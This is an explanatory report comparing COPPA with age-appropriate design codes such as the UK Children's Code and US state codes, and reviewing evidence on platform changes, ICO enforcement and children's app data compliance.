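# What evidence shows about age-appropriate design codes, and whether they fit generative AI

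## What are age-appropriate design codes, and how does COPPA differ from them?

An age-appropriate design code is a set of rules that requires online services to protect children through their design. It might require a child's account to be private by default, limit the data that companies collect about the child, or forbid screens that push children to share more data than they need to. The best-known example is the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, wrote it and has enforced it since September 2021. California, Maryland, Nebraska and Vermont have since passed design codes, and Ireland and Australia have taken up the idea.

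The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), an older US law, requires a company to get a parent's permission before it collects personal data from a child under 13. Once the parent agrees, the company may offer the product largely unchanged. A design code instead makes the company responsible for protecting children through the product's design, whether or not a parent is paying attention. Legislators wrote both kinds of rule with websites, apps and games in mind, and it is unsettled how far either applies to chatbots and AI agents (AI systems that take actions for a user).

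### How COPPA works

Congress left it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to write and enforce the detailed rule. The FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule*, an early guide for businesses, described the law's primary goal as giving parents control over what companies collect from their children online. The FTC has amended the rule, most recently in 2025, but its structure still reflects that goal.

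As of August 2026, eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* defines a child as anyone under 13, so COPPA does not protect users who are 13 or older. The rule applies only where a commercial service collects personal information. Besides names and addresses, this includes a cookie that recognises a user across websites, a photograph of a child, a recording of a child's voice, a location precise enough to identify a street, and a faceprint.

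A service falls under COPPA if it is "directed to children", or if its operator has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting data from a child. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at its subject matter, animated characters, music, the age of its models, the advertising on it and evidence about who uses it. A colouring game with cartoon animals would easily count as directed to children, but a general search engine probably would not, even though many ten-year-olds use one.

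Actual knowledge depends on what the company has learned. The FTC's guidance page *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* gives the example of an advertising network that collects data through other people's websites. The network has actual knowledge if the operator of a children's site tells it about the site, if one of its representatives recognises the site as a children's site, or if a worried parent writes in. The weakness of this test is that it gives general-audience companies a reason not to ask users' ages. A company that never asks, and never learns them from anyone else, has no duties under COPPA to the children who use its service.

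The FTC's 2025 amendments, published in the Federal Register as *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), added a definition of "mixed audience" services, which appeal to children without mainly targeting them. Such a service may ask visitors their age before it collects anything else, and then treat only those who report being under 13 as children. In practice, it often relies on a typed birthdate alone. The service must ask neutrally, so the form cannot start at an adult birth year or hint that an older answer gives access to more.

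A company that COPPA covers must then send the parent a notice. The notice sets out what data the company wants, what it will do with the data and which outside parties will receive them. Next the company must obtain verifiable parental consent, by a method "reasonably calculated, in light of available technology," to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. The rule accepts these methods, among others:

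- a signed form, or a call by telephone or video to trained staff;
- a card payment that triggers an alert to the account holder;
- a government identity document, which the company checks against a database or against a photograph of the parent's face;
- questions too hard for a 12-year-old in the same household to answer;
- an email or text message with a follow-up step, if the company will not disclose the child's data to others.

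None of these methods involves a birth or custody record. They make it likely that an adult with a card, a document or a telephone took part, but they don't show that the adult was the child's parent.

Companies do not always need prior consent. For instance, they may use a voice recording to answer a child's request if they delete it immediately afterwards. Parents who have consented can later inspect the data, have the company delete them and refuse further collection. They can also allow collection but refuse disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. Whatever the parent decides, a company cannot require more data than a game reasonably needs as a condition of playing it, or keep a child's data indefinitely. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to meet most of the 2025 changes. Mondaq's *COPPA's amended rule is now in full effect* puts the maximum penalty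 at $53,088 per violation.

COPPA does not cover most of a product's design. For example, it does not require private profiles, and it does not prohibit autoplay or notifications at midnight.

### How the Children's Code works

In section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018, Parliament required the ICO to write the Children's Code, a set of standards for services that children are likely to access. The ICO's *Background to the Children's Code* covers the drafting, from a first consultation in April 2019 and research with parents and children to the final code in August 2020. Companies then had a transition period until 2 September 2021.

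The code protects everyone under 18 and covers any service that children are likely to use, even if it wasn't designed for them. In the code's text, *Age appropriate design* (2022), the ICO interprets "likely" as more probable than not. The regulator tells companies to consider how much their content appeals to children and what they do to keep children out. The ICO explains that Parliament chose this wider wording because child protection regimes abroad had left a gap by covering only services designed for children. A company that decides the code does not apply to it should record its reasons, and must reconsider if evidence emerges that a significant number of children use the service.

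The UK code covers most commercial online services, including search engines, games, streaming services and connected toys. It also covers foreign companies that process the data of children in the UK, according to the ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code*. It does not cover schools or online counselling services, though it may cover companies that sell software to schools.

Three of the 15 standards govern how a company plans and runs its service. The company must treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration, carry out a data protection impact assessment (a written account of the risks its data use poses to children and how it will address them), and follow its own published policies. A fourth standard requires it to establish users' ages with a level of certainty appropriate to the risk, or to apply the code to all users.

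Three standards require high privacy settings by default, with location tracking and profiling switched off. Profiling means using personal data to predict what a person is like or will want. A company may depart from any of these defaults only if it can show a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. Under three other standards, a company should collect only the data a feature needs, should not share children's data without a compelling reason, and should not use the data in ways that evidence has shown to harm children's wellbeing. Another standard covers nudge techniques, which are design features that steer a user towards a choice. It forbids nudges that lead children to hand over unnecessary data or weaken their privacy, but does not mention nudges that only keep them watching.

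The remaining standards concern what the child can see and do. Explanations must suit the child's age, and children need prominent tools for using their data rights and reporting concerns. Connected toys must include the tools needed to comply with the code. The standard on parental controls does not require companies to offer them, but a company that does must tell the child about them and show an obvious sign while a parent is monitoring. This gives the child a claim to privacy even at home, whereas under COPPA the company answers to the parent.

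Under section 127 of the 2018 Act, the ICO must take the code into account when it judges whether a company has met its data protection duties, and courts must do the same where the code is relevant. Breaching the code does not itself break the law, but a company that ignores a standard will struggle to show that it used children's data fairly. The ICO can fine companies for unfair use, up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Since 5 February 2026, the underlying statute has also required companies to consider "children's higher protection matters" when they choose their technical and organisational safeguards, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, official business guidance updated in August 2026.

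The code's authority comes from data protection law, so it governs what companies do with personal data. This makes it hard to regulate a harmful feature that needs little personal data.

Elvy's *Age-Appropriate Design Code Mandates* (2024), a legal comparison of the British code, California's copy and COPPA, describes the two codes as a departure from treating parents as the main gatekeepers of children's privacy. The ICO reasoned that parents and children find it hard to make informed choices about data, and that often their only real alternative is to stay off the service. British law still requires a parent's consent when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data of a child under 13.

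### Ways to establish age

To apply any rule that treats children differently, a company needs some way to tell which users are children. The methods for doing this, called age assurance, vary a good deal in strength. With self-declaration, the user types a birthdate or ticks a box. With account-holder confirmation, an adult whose identity the company has checked vouches for the child's age. Age estimation infers a probable age from signals such as a face, account activity or writing. An outside provider can run the check and pass back only a yes or a no. An identity document is the firmest evidence. The business guidance reserves self-declaration for low-risk services, or for use alongside other checks.

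The Children's Code lets a company choose how to establish its users' ages. The company compares how sure it is of those ages with the risk that its data practices pose. If it is sure enough for that level of risk, it may apply the standards only to children. Otherwise, it can reduce the risk, become more certain of users' ages, or give all users a child's protections. The last option can satisfy the age standard even if the company doesn't know anyone's age. California's law offers the same choice.

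Age checks create privacy problems of their own. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and TikTok, is suing Vermont over its code partly on this ground. It argues that a website must collect sensitive information from every user to identify the minors, according to *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law* (Sugue, 2026). That is a litigant's claim, but the problem is real, and COPPA makes it worse because a company that scans a face to check whether a user is 12 may already have collected a child's data without consent. The FTC addressed this problem on 25 February 2026, saying that it will not act against companies that collect data solely to determine age and that it intends to review the COPPA rule, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026). To qualify, a company must comply with COPPA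 in every other respect, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*.

### The codes that followed

California's legislature unanimously passed its code, modeled on Britain's, in 2022. It applies to services that children under 18 are likely to access, a phrase it defines through six indicators. Elvy observes that many of these resemble COPPA's factors, so the two laws differ less than they seem to. One indicator goes further by covering any service that a significant number of children routinely use. Penalties reach $7,500 per child for an intentional violation, according to the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). That ruling left parts of the law blocked and lifted the injunction on the rest, which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026).

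Later states drafted their laws with that lawsuit in mind. Maryland left out an express duty to estimate age and defined "best interests" by listing harms a company must not cause, including severe and foreseeable psychological harm and highly offensive intrusions on privacy. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's November 2025 opinion in *NetChoice v. Brown*, the law remains in effect while NetChoice's challenge proceeds. In July 2026, the judge let NetChoice add a claim about interstate commerce, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026).

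Nebraska dropped any duty to assess the harms of content. According to CSG Midwest's *Nebraska among states with new laws in 2025* (2025), its law also covers a much smaller set of companies than Maryland's. Companies must have more than $25 million in annual revenue and earn half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data, while in Maryland either condition is enough. A 2026 Nebraska bill, LB 838, broadens Nebraska's group. Nebraska's statute, the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 504* (2025), takes the phrase "actual knowledge" from COPPA but defines it to include inferences the company has drawn about a user's age, so a company that has inferred that a user is 14 cannot claim not to know.

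| Regime | Age covered | Scope test | Main duty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA (US) | Under 13 | Directed to children, or actual knowledge | Notify parents and obtain their consent | In force; amended rule fully applies since April 2026 |
| Children's Code (UK) | Under 18 | Likely to be accessed by children | Meet 15 standards on data and design | Enforced since September 2021 |
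| Online Safety Act (UK) | Under 18 | User-to-user and search services that children are likely to access | Assess risks and protect children from harmful content | Children's duties in force since July 2025 |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Minors | Online platforms accessible to minors, except the smallest firms | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security | In force since February 2024 |
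| Fundamentals (Ireland) | Under 18 | Aimed at children or likely to be accessed by them | Protect all users as children, or verify age in proportion to risk | Regulator's guidance since December 2021 |
| California code | Under 18 | Likely to be accessed, on six indicators | Estimate age or protect everyone; private defaults | Partly in force since April 2026 |
| Maryland code | Under 18 | Reasonably likely to be accessed | Act in children's best interests; assess risks | In force since October 2024; lawsuit continues |
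| Nebraska code | Under 18 | Revenue and data thresholds; exempts services that know under 2% of users are minors | Offer design controls, such as time limits | In force since January 2026; enforceable since July |
| Vermont code | Under 18 | Reasonably likely to be accessed | Duty of care over design and data use; age assurance | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; lawsuit filed |
| Children's Online Privacy Code (Australia) | Under 18 | Likely to be accessed by children | Follow privacy rules specific to children | Statutory deadline of 10 December 2026 |

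The Online Safety Act covers some of the same companies as the Children's Code, but it deals mainly with content, and a different regulator, Ofcom, enforces it.

Minimum-age bans do not belong in the table because they keep children out without changing the product, while design codes let children in and change the product for them. Australia is pursuing both. Since December 2025, it has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Several American states, including Massachusetts, Minnesota and California, are considering bans, as Molly Buckley, who opposes the bills, noted in a June 2026 post among Techdirt's *age estimation* stories. A Texas law instead requires app stores to stop minors from downloading apps without parental consent, and Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reports that the state may now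 enforce it.

Supporters of design codes tend to stress that the codes change services rather than restrict children's access to them. IAPP's *Nebraska, Vermont's Age Appropriate Design Codes look to bolster children's online safety* quotes the Nebraska governor's office as saying that the state's law "doesn't say that minors can't use these services". The privacy group EPIC wrote its model code to avoid both parental consent for social media and compulsory age verification. But a code can also lead companies to exclude children, which some may find cheaper than redesigning their services. Under the Children's Code, a company whose service is unsuitable for children should focus on keeping them out, and if it succeeds, the code no longer applies to it.

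### Seven mechanisms and three levels of evidence

The regimes combine a small number of mechanisms, and one of them can work in a product where another fails:

- Scope tests settle which services owe children anything.
- Age assurance settles which users receive the protection.
- Parental consent and parental controls both rely on a parent, who must either give permission or find a tool and switch it on.
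- Protective defaults are safe settings that apply from the start unless someone changes them.
- Limits on data and profiling restrict what a company may collect, keep, share or infer.
- Limits on nudge techniques restrict designs that steer a child towards sharing more or, in some laws, staying longer.
- Risk assessment obliges a company to record the dangers of a product to children and what it does about them.

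When people say that one of these codes or laws works, they may mean that a company announced a change, that the product complies when somebody tests it, or that children's lives changed as a result.

Private accounts by default show how much design codes differ from COPPA. Elvy reports that YouTube responded to the Children's Code by making uploads private by default for users aged 13 to 17, and that Instagram and TikTok then made children's profiles private by default. *Five years of the Children's Code*, by the campaign group 5Rights Foundation, also lists private accounts among the changes that the code pushed companies to make. This is good evidence that companies announced these changes, and fair evidence that the code was one reason for them.

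To check whether the product complies, a tester has to open an account as a 14-year-old and see whether the profile is private from the first day. The tester also needs to find out whether the company switched over existing accounts, and whether a prompt a week later invites the child to go public. Even if the company's announcement is accurate, many children can still be unprotected, because the default depends on the age the company has on file, and a 12-year-old who entered an adult's birth year gets an adult's account.

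A platform could pass every such test and leave children no better off. A private profile keeps strangers from seeing a child's posts, but it doesn't stop a classmate who is already an approved follower from bullying the child. Teenagers who want an audience can change the setting or move to another app. To show a benefit, researchers would have to measure an outcome, such as unwanted contact from strangers, before and after the change, and compare it with the same outcome among similar children whose accounts didn't change. Without that comparison, a fall in unwanted contact after 2021 could equally be due to other product changes or, in later years, the Online Safety Act.

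## Did companies change their products because of the UK Children's Code?

Large platforms changed many of their settings for children in 2021, the year the ICO began to enforce the Children's Code, and the code was very likely one of the reasons. It is much harder to tell how many of them the companies would have changed anyway. Most of the evidence comes from lists of company announcements and the ICO's reviews of its own work.

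### What the companies announced

The fullest list of product changes is in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), which covers Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Wood searched the companies' websites and press coverage for changes meant to improve children's privacy or safety between 2017 and early 2024, and counted each change separately even when one press release announced several. He recorded 128, of which Meta made 61, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The yearly total peaked at 42 in 2021.

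Before 2021 the companies had mostly added optional tools, such as comment filters. In 2021 they made 25 changes to defaults, 21 of them in the summer and early autumn, around the code's deadline of 2 September. In July, for example, Instagram began making accounts private by default for new users under 16, or under 18 in some countries. Meta also stopped advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests, leaving only age, gender and location. Of the 128 changes over the whole period, 63 were to defaults and 37 were tools. The other 28 gave children and parents information or improved support, such as abuse reporting.

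A count like this gives a small change the same weight as a large one. Instagram's night-time reminder to teenagers who have been scrolling for more than ten minutes counts once, and so does a switch to private accounts. Some items, such as an optional chronological feed, were for users of all ages. The list also omits changes the companies never announced. People told Wood's team about several of these, some of them major. Wood wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed and why. Eight replied, and none answered in full.

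A second count comes from Children and Screens, an American research institute. In *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, Mootz and Blocker found 91 changes at YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search. Their team read press releases from May 2018 to September 2023 and included a change if it affected children in the UK and brought the platform closer to the code. They describe all 91 as "catalyzed by the Code", but a change could meet these criteria whatever the company's reason for making it. Their examples include Instagram's filter for bullying comments and YouTube's warning to people about to post something offensive, which the companies might well have built without any data protection code. This count also doesn't independently confirm the first one, because Wood checked his list against it and added the few changes he had missed.

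In a follow-up that added games and AI chatbots, Wood examined 70 platforms and recorded 108 changes made between 2024 and 2026. Only five platforms answered his requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources, according to the summary in 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026). At Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat, tools such as parental controls had overtaken defaults as the largest category of change, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). Defaults, which Wood defines to include age checks, were still the largest category at the other platforms, many of which had introduced such checks.

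The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for the code and helps run the research centre behind both studies, believes the four largest companies are retreating. It argues in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that optional tools shift responsibility to users and leave risky but profitable default practices untouched. But the figures could also reflect changes the companies had already made. Both studies count new changes, so a company that made teenagers' accounts private in 2021 has no such change left to announce in 2025, even if it has kept every protection. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to list the defaults in force and those still missing on each platform each year. A later section covers whether defaults protect children better than parental controls.

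### What the ICO found when it reviewed its own work

The ICO's first evaluation, *Children's code evaluation* (March 2023), concluded that many companies had made changes attributable to the code, though companies had not yet fully implemented it. Some might put off large changes until they retired old products. Complying had cost companies money, but the costs fell over time, and a few companies saw a marketing advantage in complying. ICO economists who had not helped to develop or run the code carried out the evaluation, using a consultation and research with companies, children, parents and teachers.

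A later review, the ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025), gives firmer numbers but covers only the first year of a push, begun in April 2024, to make social media and video platforms follow the code. ICO staff reviewed 34 platforms by opening accounts as if they were children of different ages and noting the settings each child would get. The ICO then contacted 32 platforms about their practices. By the end of May 2025, eight had made improvements after the ICO stepped in.

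| What the ICO raised | Platforms engaged | Made changes | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds that recommend harmful content or keep children online too long | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Location sharing off by default | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Use of under-13s' data | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The rows overlap because the ICO raised several subjects with some platforms. In the advertising and private profiles rows, the four include a platform whose changes the ICO did not attribute to its own work. Some of the platforms that made no change did not need to, including six on advertising. One platform left the UK market during the year and another seemed to be leaving. The ICO had raised concerns with both, but could not tell whether it had influenced their decisions.

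The ICO estimated that the improvements affected at least 747,000 children aged 3 to 17, or 6% of that age group in the UK. It used survey data on which platforms children use, along with population statistics, to count the children who use a platform that had changed something. The figure therefore includes children who never noticed the change or whose accounts it did not alter. The ICO acknowledged that it had no evidence yet of how children were experiencing the changes. Its higher estimate of up to 3 million includes platforms that were only planning changes and counts a child once for each platform the child uses.

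The ICO used two kinds of evidence to link the changes to its own work. Staff who had run the programme were "relatively confident" that it had at least partly caused most of the changes. The ICO also interviewed three of the companies, and these case studies show what the changes involved in practice.

Dailymotion, a French video platform, added a pop-up that reminds children not to reveal personal information before they upload a video. It also wrote a short version of its terms and privacy policy in plainer language. The work took its team a few hours. Dailymotion told the ICO that it would have done something for children anyway, but later and differently, and that it had not thought of these measures before talking with the ICO. Of the product changes in the review, these are the most clearly linked to the ICO. The changes are modest, and Dailymotion did not track how many users saw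 them.

X made larger changes. It stopped showing adverts to under-18s, removed their option to share a precise location, and opened a help centre for children and parents. But X said it would have made the advertising change even without the Code, to match its global policy, and it could not say whether it would have made the others.

Yubo, a social app popular for live video, improved its documentation and gave the ICO a copy of its data protection impact assessment. It also stopped showing adverts to children. The code does not require this and the ICO had not recommended it, but Yubo said that the general expectation of less advertising to children had helped it decide quickly. The ICO's involvement seems to have sped up decisions that Yubo and Dailymotion were already inclined to make.

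The ICO believes its influence went beyond these conversations. Of the 32 platforms, 13 said they had made or planned improvements on subjects the ICO had not raised. Some had acted because they knew the ICO was about to publish a table naming platforms and describing their practices. This is plausible, and the prospect of the table also prompted replies from platforms that had ignored earlier letters. But the ICO lists other possible causes for the changes it recorded, including Ofcom, foreign data protection authorities and public concern about children online.

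### Was the code the cause?

To isolate the code's effect, a researcher might compare how British and American teenagers' accounts changed after September 2021, a method known as difference-in-differences. But companies often change their products everywhere at once. Dailymotion applied its changes worldwide, and a TikTok executive told the US Senate in 2021 that the company had voluntarily adopted much of the code in the United States. If American teenagers received the same private accounts as British ones, the comparison would show no effect even if the code had caused both changes. Another country's law may also have prompted a worldwide change.

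Other laws could also have prompted these changes. Parliament was already examining a draft Online Safety Bill in September 2021, and the EU's Digital Services Act followed. The number of changes rose again in 2023, as the Digital Services Act began to apply and the Online Safety Act passed. Snap made most of its changes that year, which fits these laws better than the Children's Code. Changes to advertising coincided with more than one law. The companies restricted targeting of children in 2021, when the code took effect, and by 2023 all four had stopped using profiles to target children with adverts, as the Digital Services Act would require. The period Mootz and Blocker studied also includes the year after California passed its own code, which makes the UK code's effect harder to isolate.

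The companies' announcements do little to show whether the Children's Code caused the changes. In the announcements he examined, Wood found four references to the Digital Services Act, one to an EU directive on audiovisual media, and none to the Children's Code or any other law. He suggests that companies avoid crediting regulation because doing so might encourage more of it. That may be right, but companies do name a law when it suits them. Posos Devrani's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026) reports that in the follow-up study, many platforms cited the Online Safety Act as their reason for introducing age checks. Age checks annoy users, so companies have good reason to blame the law for them, but they may prefer to take the credit for private accounts.

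Even so, the timing makes it unlikely that the code had no effect. By Wood's figures, companies made about three changes to defaults a year from 2017 to 2020, 25 in 2021, and roughly 12 a year from 2022 until early 2024. General political pressure could explain a rise in announcements of every kind, but it less easily explains why companies moved from optional tools to defaults in the months around the deadline of a code that requires high privacy by default. The draft Online Safety Bill is a weaker explanation for the private accounts in particular, since it dealt mainly with content.

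Company representatives were also more forthcoming with legislators than in press releases. Theo Bertram of TikTok told a House of Commons committee in September 2020, a year before enforcement began, that the code was "already changing our business operations." Google told Parliament in 2021 that it was adding protections for children and teenagers to comply with the code. A Snap executive told the US Senate that her company had complied and was considering how to apply the code in other markets.

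There is reason for some skepticism about these statements. In their evidence on the Online Safety Bill, the companies praised the code and complained that the bill did not match it, so praising the code helped them argue against the bill. All four also belong to NetChoice, which sued to block California's version of the code. Still, it would be odd for a company to tell legislators that a rule was changing its business if the rule had no effect. Together with the timing, the testimony makes it reasonable to attribute some of the 2021 defaults to the code, though nobody can yet say what share.

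Nearly everyone who has assessed the code has a stake in it. The ICO wrote the code and carried out both of its own reviews, though it hopes to commission outside research for the final review of its strategy if the budget allows. Wood is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, as LSE notes, and the chair of 5Rights co-signed the foreword to his first study. In their summary, Mootz and Blocker criticise the companies for letting NetChoice attack standards that the two authors believe make children safer. These interests don't make the counts of changes wrong. Wood linked each change to the company's announcement so that others can check it, and his second study is unflattering to the regulators. The interests matter more when an author claims that the code caused a change, because that claim depends on judgement.

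### Fines and their limits

The largest fines came late, and the two best-documented ones concern children whom the companies' own rules barred. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for unlawfully using the data of children under 13. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) puts the number of children at more than 1.4 million, while *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (The News International, 2026) gives the ICO's estimate for 2020 as around 1.75 million. TikTok lost an appeal in August 2026, then dropped its challenge and agreed to pay in September. The children in the 2020 estimate were using TikTok before the ICO began to enforce the code, so the case shows the strength of the underlying data protection law more than that of the code.

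Reddit's £14.47 million fine in February 2026 relates more closely to what the code asks for. Reddit's terms excluded children under 13, but it had no robust way of checking ages, and the ICO concluded that it therefore had no lawful basis for using those children's data. Reddit did allow users aged 13 and over, but before January 2025 it had not carried out the required assessment of the risks that its use of data posed to children, according to Smalley (2026), in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*. Reddit still disagrees with the decision but has withdrawn its appeal and must pay in full, according to Wraight (2026), in *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*. The ICO has also fined Imgur, an image-sharing site, for failing to protect children's data.

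The ICO fined Reddit more than four years after the code became enforceable. Respondents to the 2023 evaluation had already complained about slow enforcement, and the ICO replied that it preferred to start with advice and audits and move on to penalties where necessary. 5Rights Foundation argues that this approach has kept the code from delivering what it promised. It wants the ICO to state publicly what each company must change and then check that the company has done so. It also wants the government to write the code into primary legislation.

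The evidence supports part of that argument. The burst of new defaults in 2021 came before the ICO had fined anyone for breaching the code's standards, so a deadline and the possibility of a penalty were apparently enough to change some simple settings. Platforms changed a few more in response to ICO letters in 2024 and 2025. The letters had no visible effect on recommendation feeds, which choose what a child sees next and are central to how these platforms hold attention. None of the seven platforms the ICO contacted about feeds had changed theirs by May 2025. The ICO invited two of them to a voluntary audit, and both refused but agreed to explain how their systems worked. The ICO said it had spent the year learning about these systems, and in March 2025 it announced an investigation into how TikTok uses the data of 13- to 17-year-olds to recommend content.

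Larger or faster fines might not have changed the feeds. British and European regulators stepped up enforcement in 2026, but Wood's second study found no evidence so far that this was altering the companies' broader strategy. A fine for admitting under-13s gives a company a reason to check ages, but much less reason to redesign the feed that a 15-year-old is allowed to use.

### Satisfying the rule while the risk remains

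Posos Devrani, a communications scholar at the Turkish-German University in Istanbul, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same two studies by Wood. She argues that regulation has made companies act, and that they have learned which actions satisfy a regulator. Parental controls are easy to announce, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether anyone uses them. A company can therefore keep adding them and build a long record of compliance while children face much the same risks as before.

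She blames rules that reward companies for reporting changes without testing whether the changes work. Her main example is section 49(1) of the Online Safety Act, which treats a company that follows Ofcom's codes as having met its legal duty. She argues that this gives companies no reason to do more, even when they know a danger remains.

However, that mechanism is part of the Online Safety Act. The Children's Code contains no such guarantee, and the ICO can still find that a company used children's data unfairly after adopting private defaults. The shift towards parental controls is also only indirect evidence of the companies' motives. Posos Devrani acknowledges that the four largest platforms may have turned to tools because they had already built their main defaults. Her case would be stronger if researchers could show that the companies knew the tools did little, or that they had not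 built defaults that would have worked.

Her criticism of the evidence is harder to answer, because a count of changes cannot show whether children are safer, and the companies hold most of the data that could. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data. Posos Devrani wants to build on that requirement so that independent teams can test the protections.

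## Do apps and websites obey COPPA?

In 2018, more than half of the popular children's apps on Google's Android store sent out data in ways that may have broken COPPA. By 2023 far fewer did, probably in large part because Google had tightened the store's rules. These findings cover only apps made for children. Researchers know much less about the general-audience apps and websites that children also use.

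### How researchers test an app

An app that breaks COPPA usually sends a child's data somewhere, and outsiders can record this. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues tested 5,855 of the most popular free children's apps this way in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018). They ran each app for ten minutes while a script tapped and swiped at random. The phone used a modified version of Android that logged each time the app read protected information, such as the phone's location, and another program captured the traffic leaving the phone, including encrypted traffic. The researchers then checked which companies had received which data.

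Random taps are a crude imitation of a child, but they can show that an app sent out the phone's location without first getting a parent's verified permission, because a script can't sign a form or show an identity document. Of the apps that sent personal information, 87% had at least one version that did so before the script made any taps.

*The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance* (Alomar, Reardon and colleagues, 2025), a later study by some of the same researchers, reports that 57% of apps had potential violations in 2018. One common problem involved the advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. Owners can reset it, but 39% of all the apps sent it together with a more permanent identifier, which makes resetting it pointless. About 19% sent identifiers to companies whose own terms forbid their use in children's apps.

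Reyes and colleagues call these "potential" violations because COPPA lets a company collect an identifier without consent for its "internal operations", which include showing adverts that aren't based on the child's past activity. Whether sending the identifier was lawful can therefore depend on what the recipient does with it, which a test on a phone cannot reveal. In a trial on 401 apps, the test's script also failed to reach 39% of the screens that a human tester found. The results are therefore a minimum for what the apps send, but not for how often they break the law, because some of what they send may be lawful.

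Certification made no visible difference. COPPA allows approved organisations to certify products, and certified companies face more lenient enforcement. The researchers found 237 certified apps, of which 66% sent persistent identifiers and a third sent them to companies that bar children's apps. All 5,855 apps in the study belonged to Google's Designed for Families programme, whose developers promise to comply with COPPA.

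### What had changed by 2023

Google then made its rules more specific. It barred developers from collecting the advertising ID from children. It allowed apps mainly for children to carry advertising software only from companies on its list. From July 2022, developers also had to publish a label showing what data each app collects.

Alomar and colleagues tested whether these rules had achieved what the law alone had not. They searched the store for children's apps, using Google's badges and words such as "preschool", and could test 7,377 apps from 3,390 developers. They ran two rounds of tests between February and July 2023, again with ten minutes of random taps. Newer versions of Android restrict access to the advertising ID, so they used phones with an older version to make sure the results reflected the developers' own choices.

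| What the apps did | 2018 study | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the advertising ID | 59% | 8.8% |
| Sent location coordinates | 3% | 0.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.8% | One app |
| Sent personal data unencrypted | 40% | Under 1% |
| Told the advertising company Unity that the app was for children | 16.5% of apps using Unity | 61% of apps using Unity |

The two samples differ, as the authors acknowledge, because the later one includes apps outside the Designed for Families programme. Their results allow a closer comparison using the 3,684 apps that displayed the programme's badge in 2023. Of these, 10% sent the advertising ID to a recipient other than Google's own measurement service, or 19% if that service is included. Either figure is a large fall from 59%, but the higher one shows that Google itself was receiving an identifier that it tells developers not to collect from children.

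Most of the remaining problems came from software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made components that developers add to an app to show adverts or count users. Many SDKs have a setting for children's apps, but it doesn't always stop data collection. Of the 56 apps that sent the advertising ID to the advertising company ironSource, 73% had correctly told ironSource that their users were children. No app that correctly used the setting from Vungle, another advertising company, sent Vungle the ID. A developer can therefore follow an SDK's instructions and still break Google's rule because of how the advertising company built the SDK. Google's list offers limited protection against this because the companies on it certify themselves.

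The labels were often missing or inaccurate too. Of the 828 apps that the researchers saw sending personal data, 491 had this problem, including 109 that declared they collected and shared no data.

The researchers also invited 2,378 developers to take a survey, and 53 completed it. About three-quarters knew that SDKs had privacy settings, but 64% found them hard to use, and 60% filled in their labels without checking what their apps were sending. One developer said "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random" and described waiting to see whether Google objected. With so few replies, the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that many violations come from confusion. A quick rejection notice from the store may correct that kind of mistake better than a lawsuit years later.

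Other measurements show how much the result depends on the method. *Not Seen, Not Heard in the Digital World!* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2023) examined 3,627 apps from the store's children's section, collected in 2021, and reported that 81% contained trackers that Google doesn't allow in children's apps. But that figure comes from searching the apps' code, which shows that a tracker is present but not whether it is active. It also counts Google's own analytics and payment tools, although the list used as the standard covers advertising software. When the researchers ran the apps for five minutes without touching them, 3.8% sent identifying data to trackers, and some of that data was as minor as the phone's model. *On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (Lopes, Ta and Korkontzelos, 2023) checked 91 apps, mainly against European and British rules,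 and also found that a significant number did not comply.

### Did Google achieve what the law could not?

Alomar and colleagues think Google's policies are the likely reason for the improvement, and there is a good case for this. COPPA had covered persistent identifiers since 2013, and the FTC did not amend the rule again until 2025, so a change in the rule can't explain the improvement. Google can also apply its policies to every developer in its store, including those abroad whom the FTC would struggle to sue. In the survey, 40% of developers said that the store might remove their app if they didn't use the privacy settings.

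The study has no comparison group, however, and other things changed besides Google's policies. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, California passed its own privacy law, and the FTC brought more cases. Encryption may have spread just as quickly through apps for adults. A stronger test would compare children's apps with adult apps over the same years, or with children's apps in a store without such rules.

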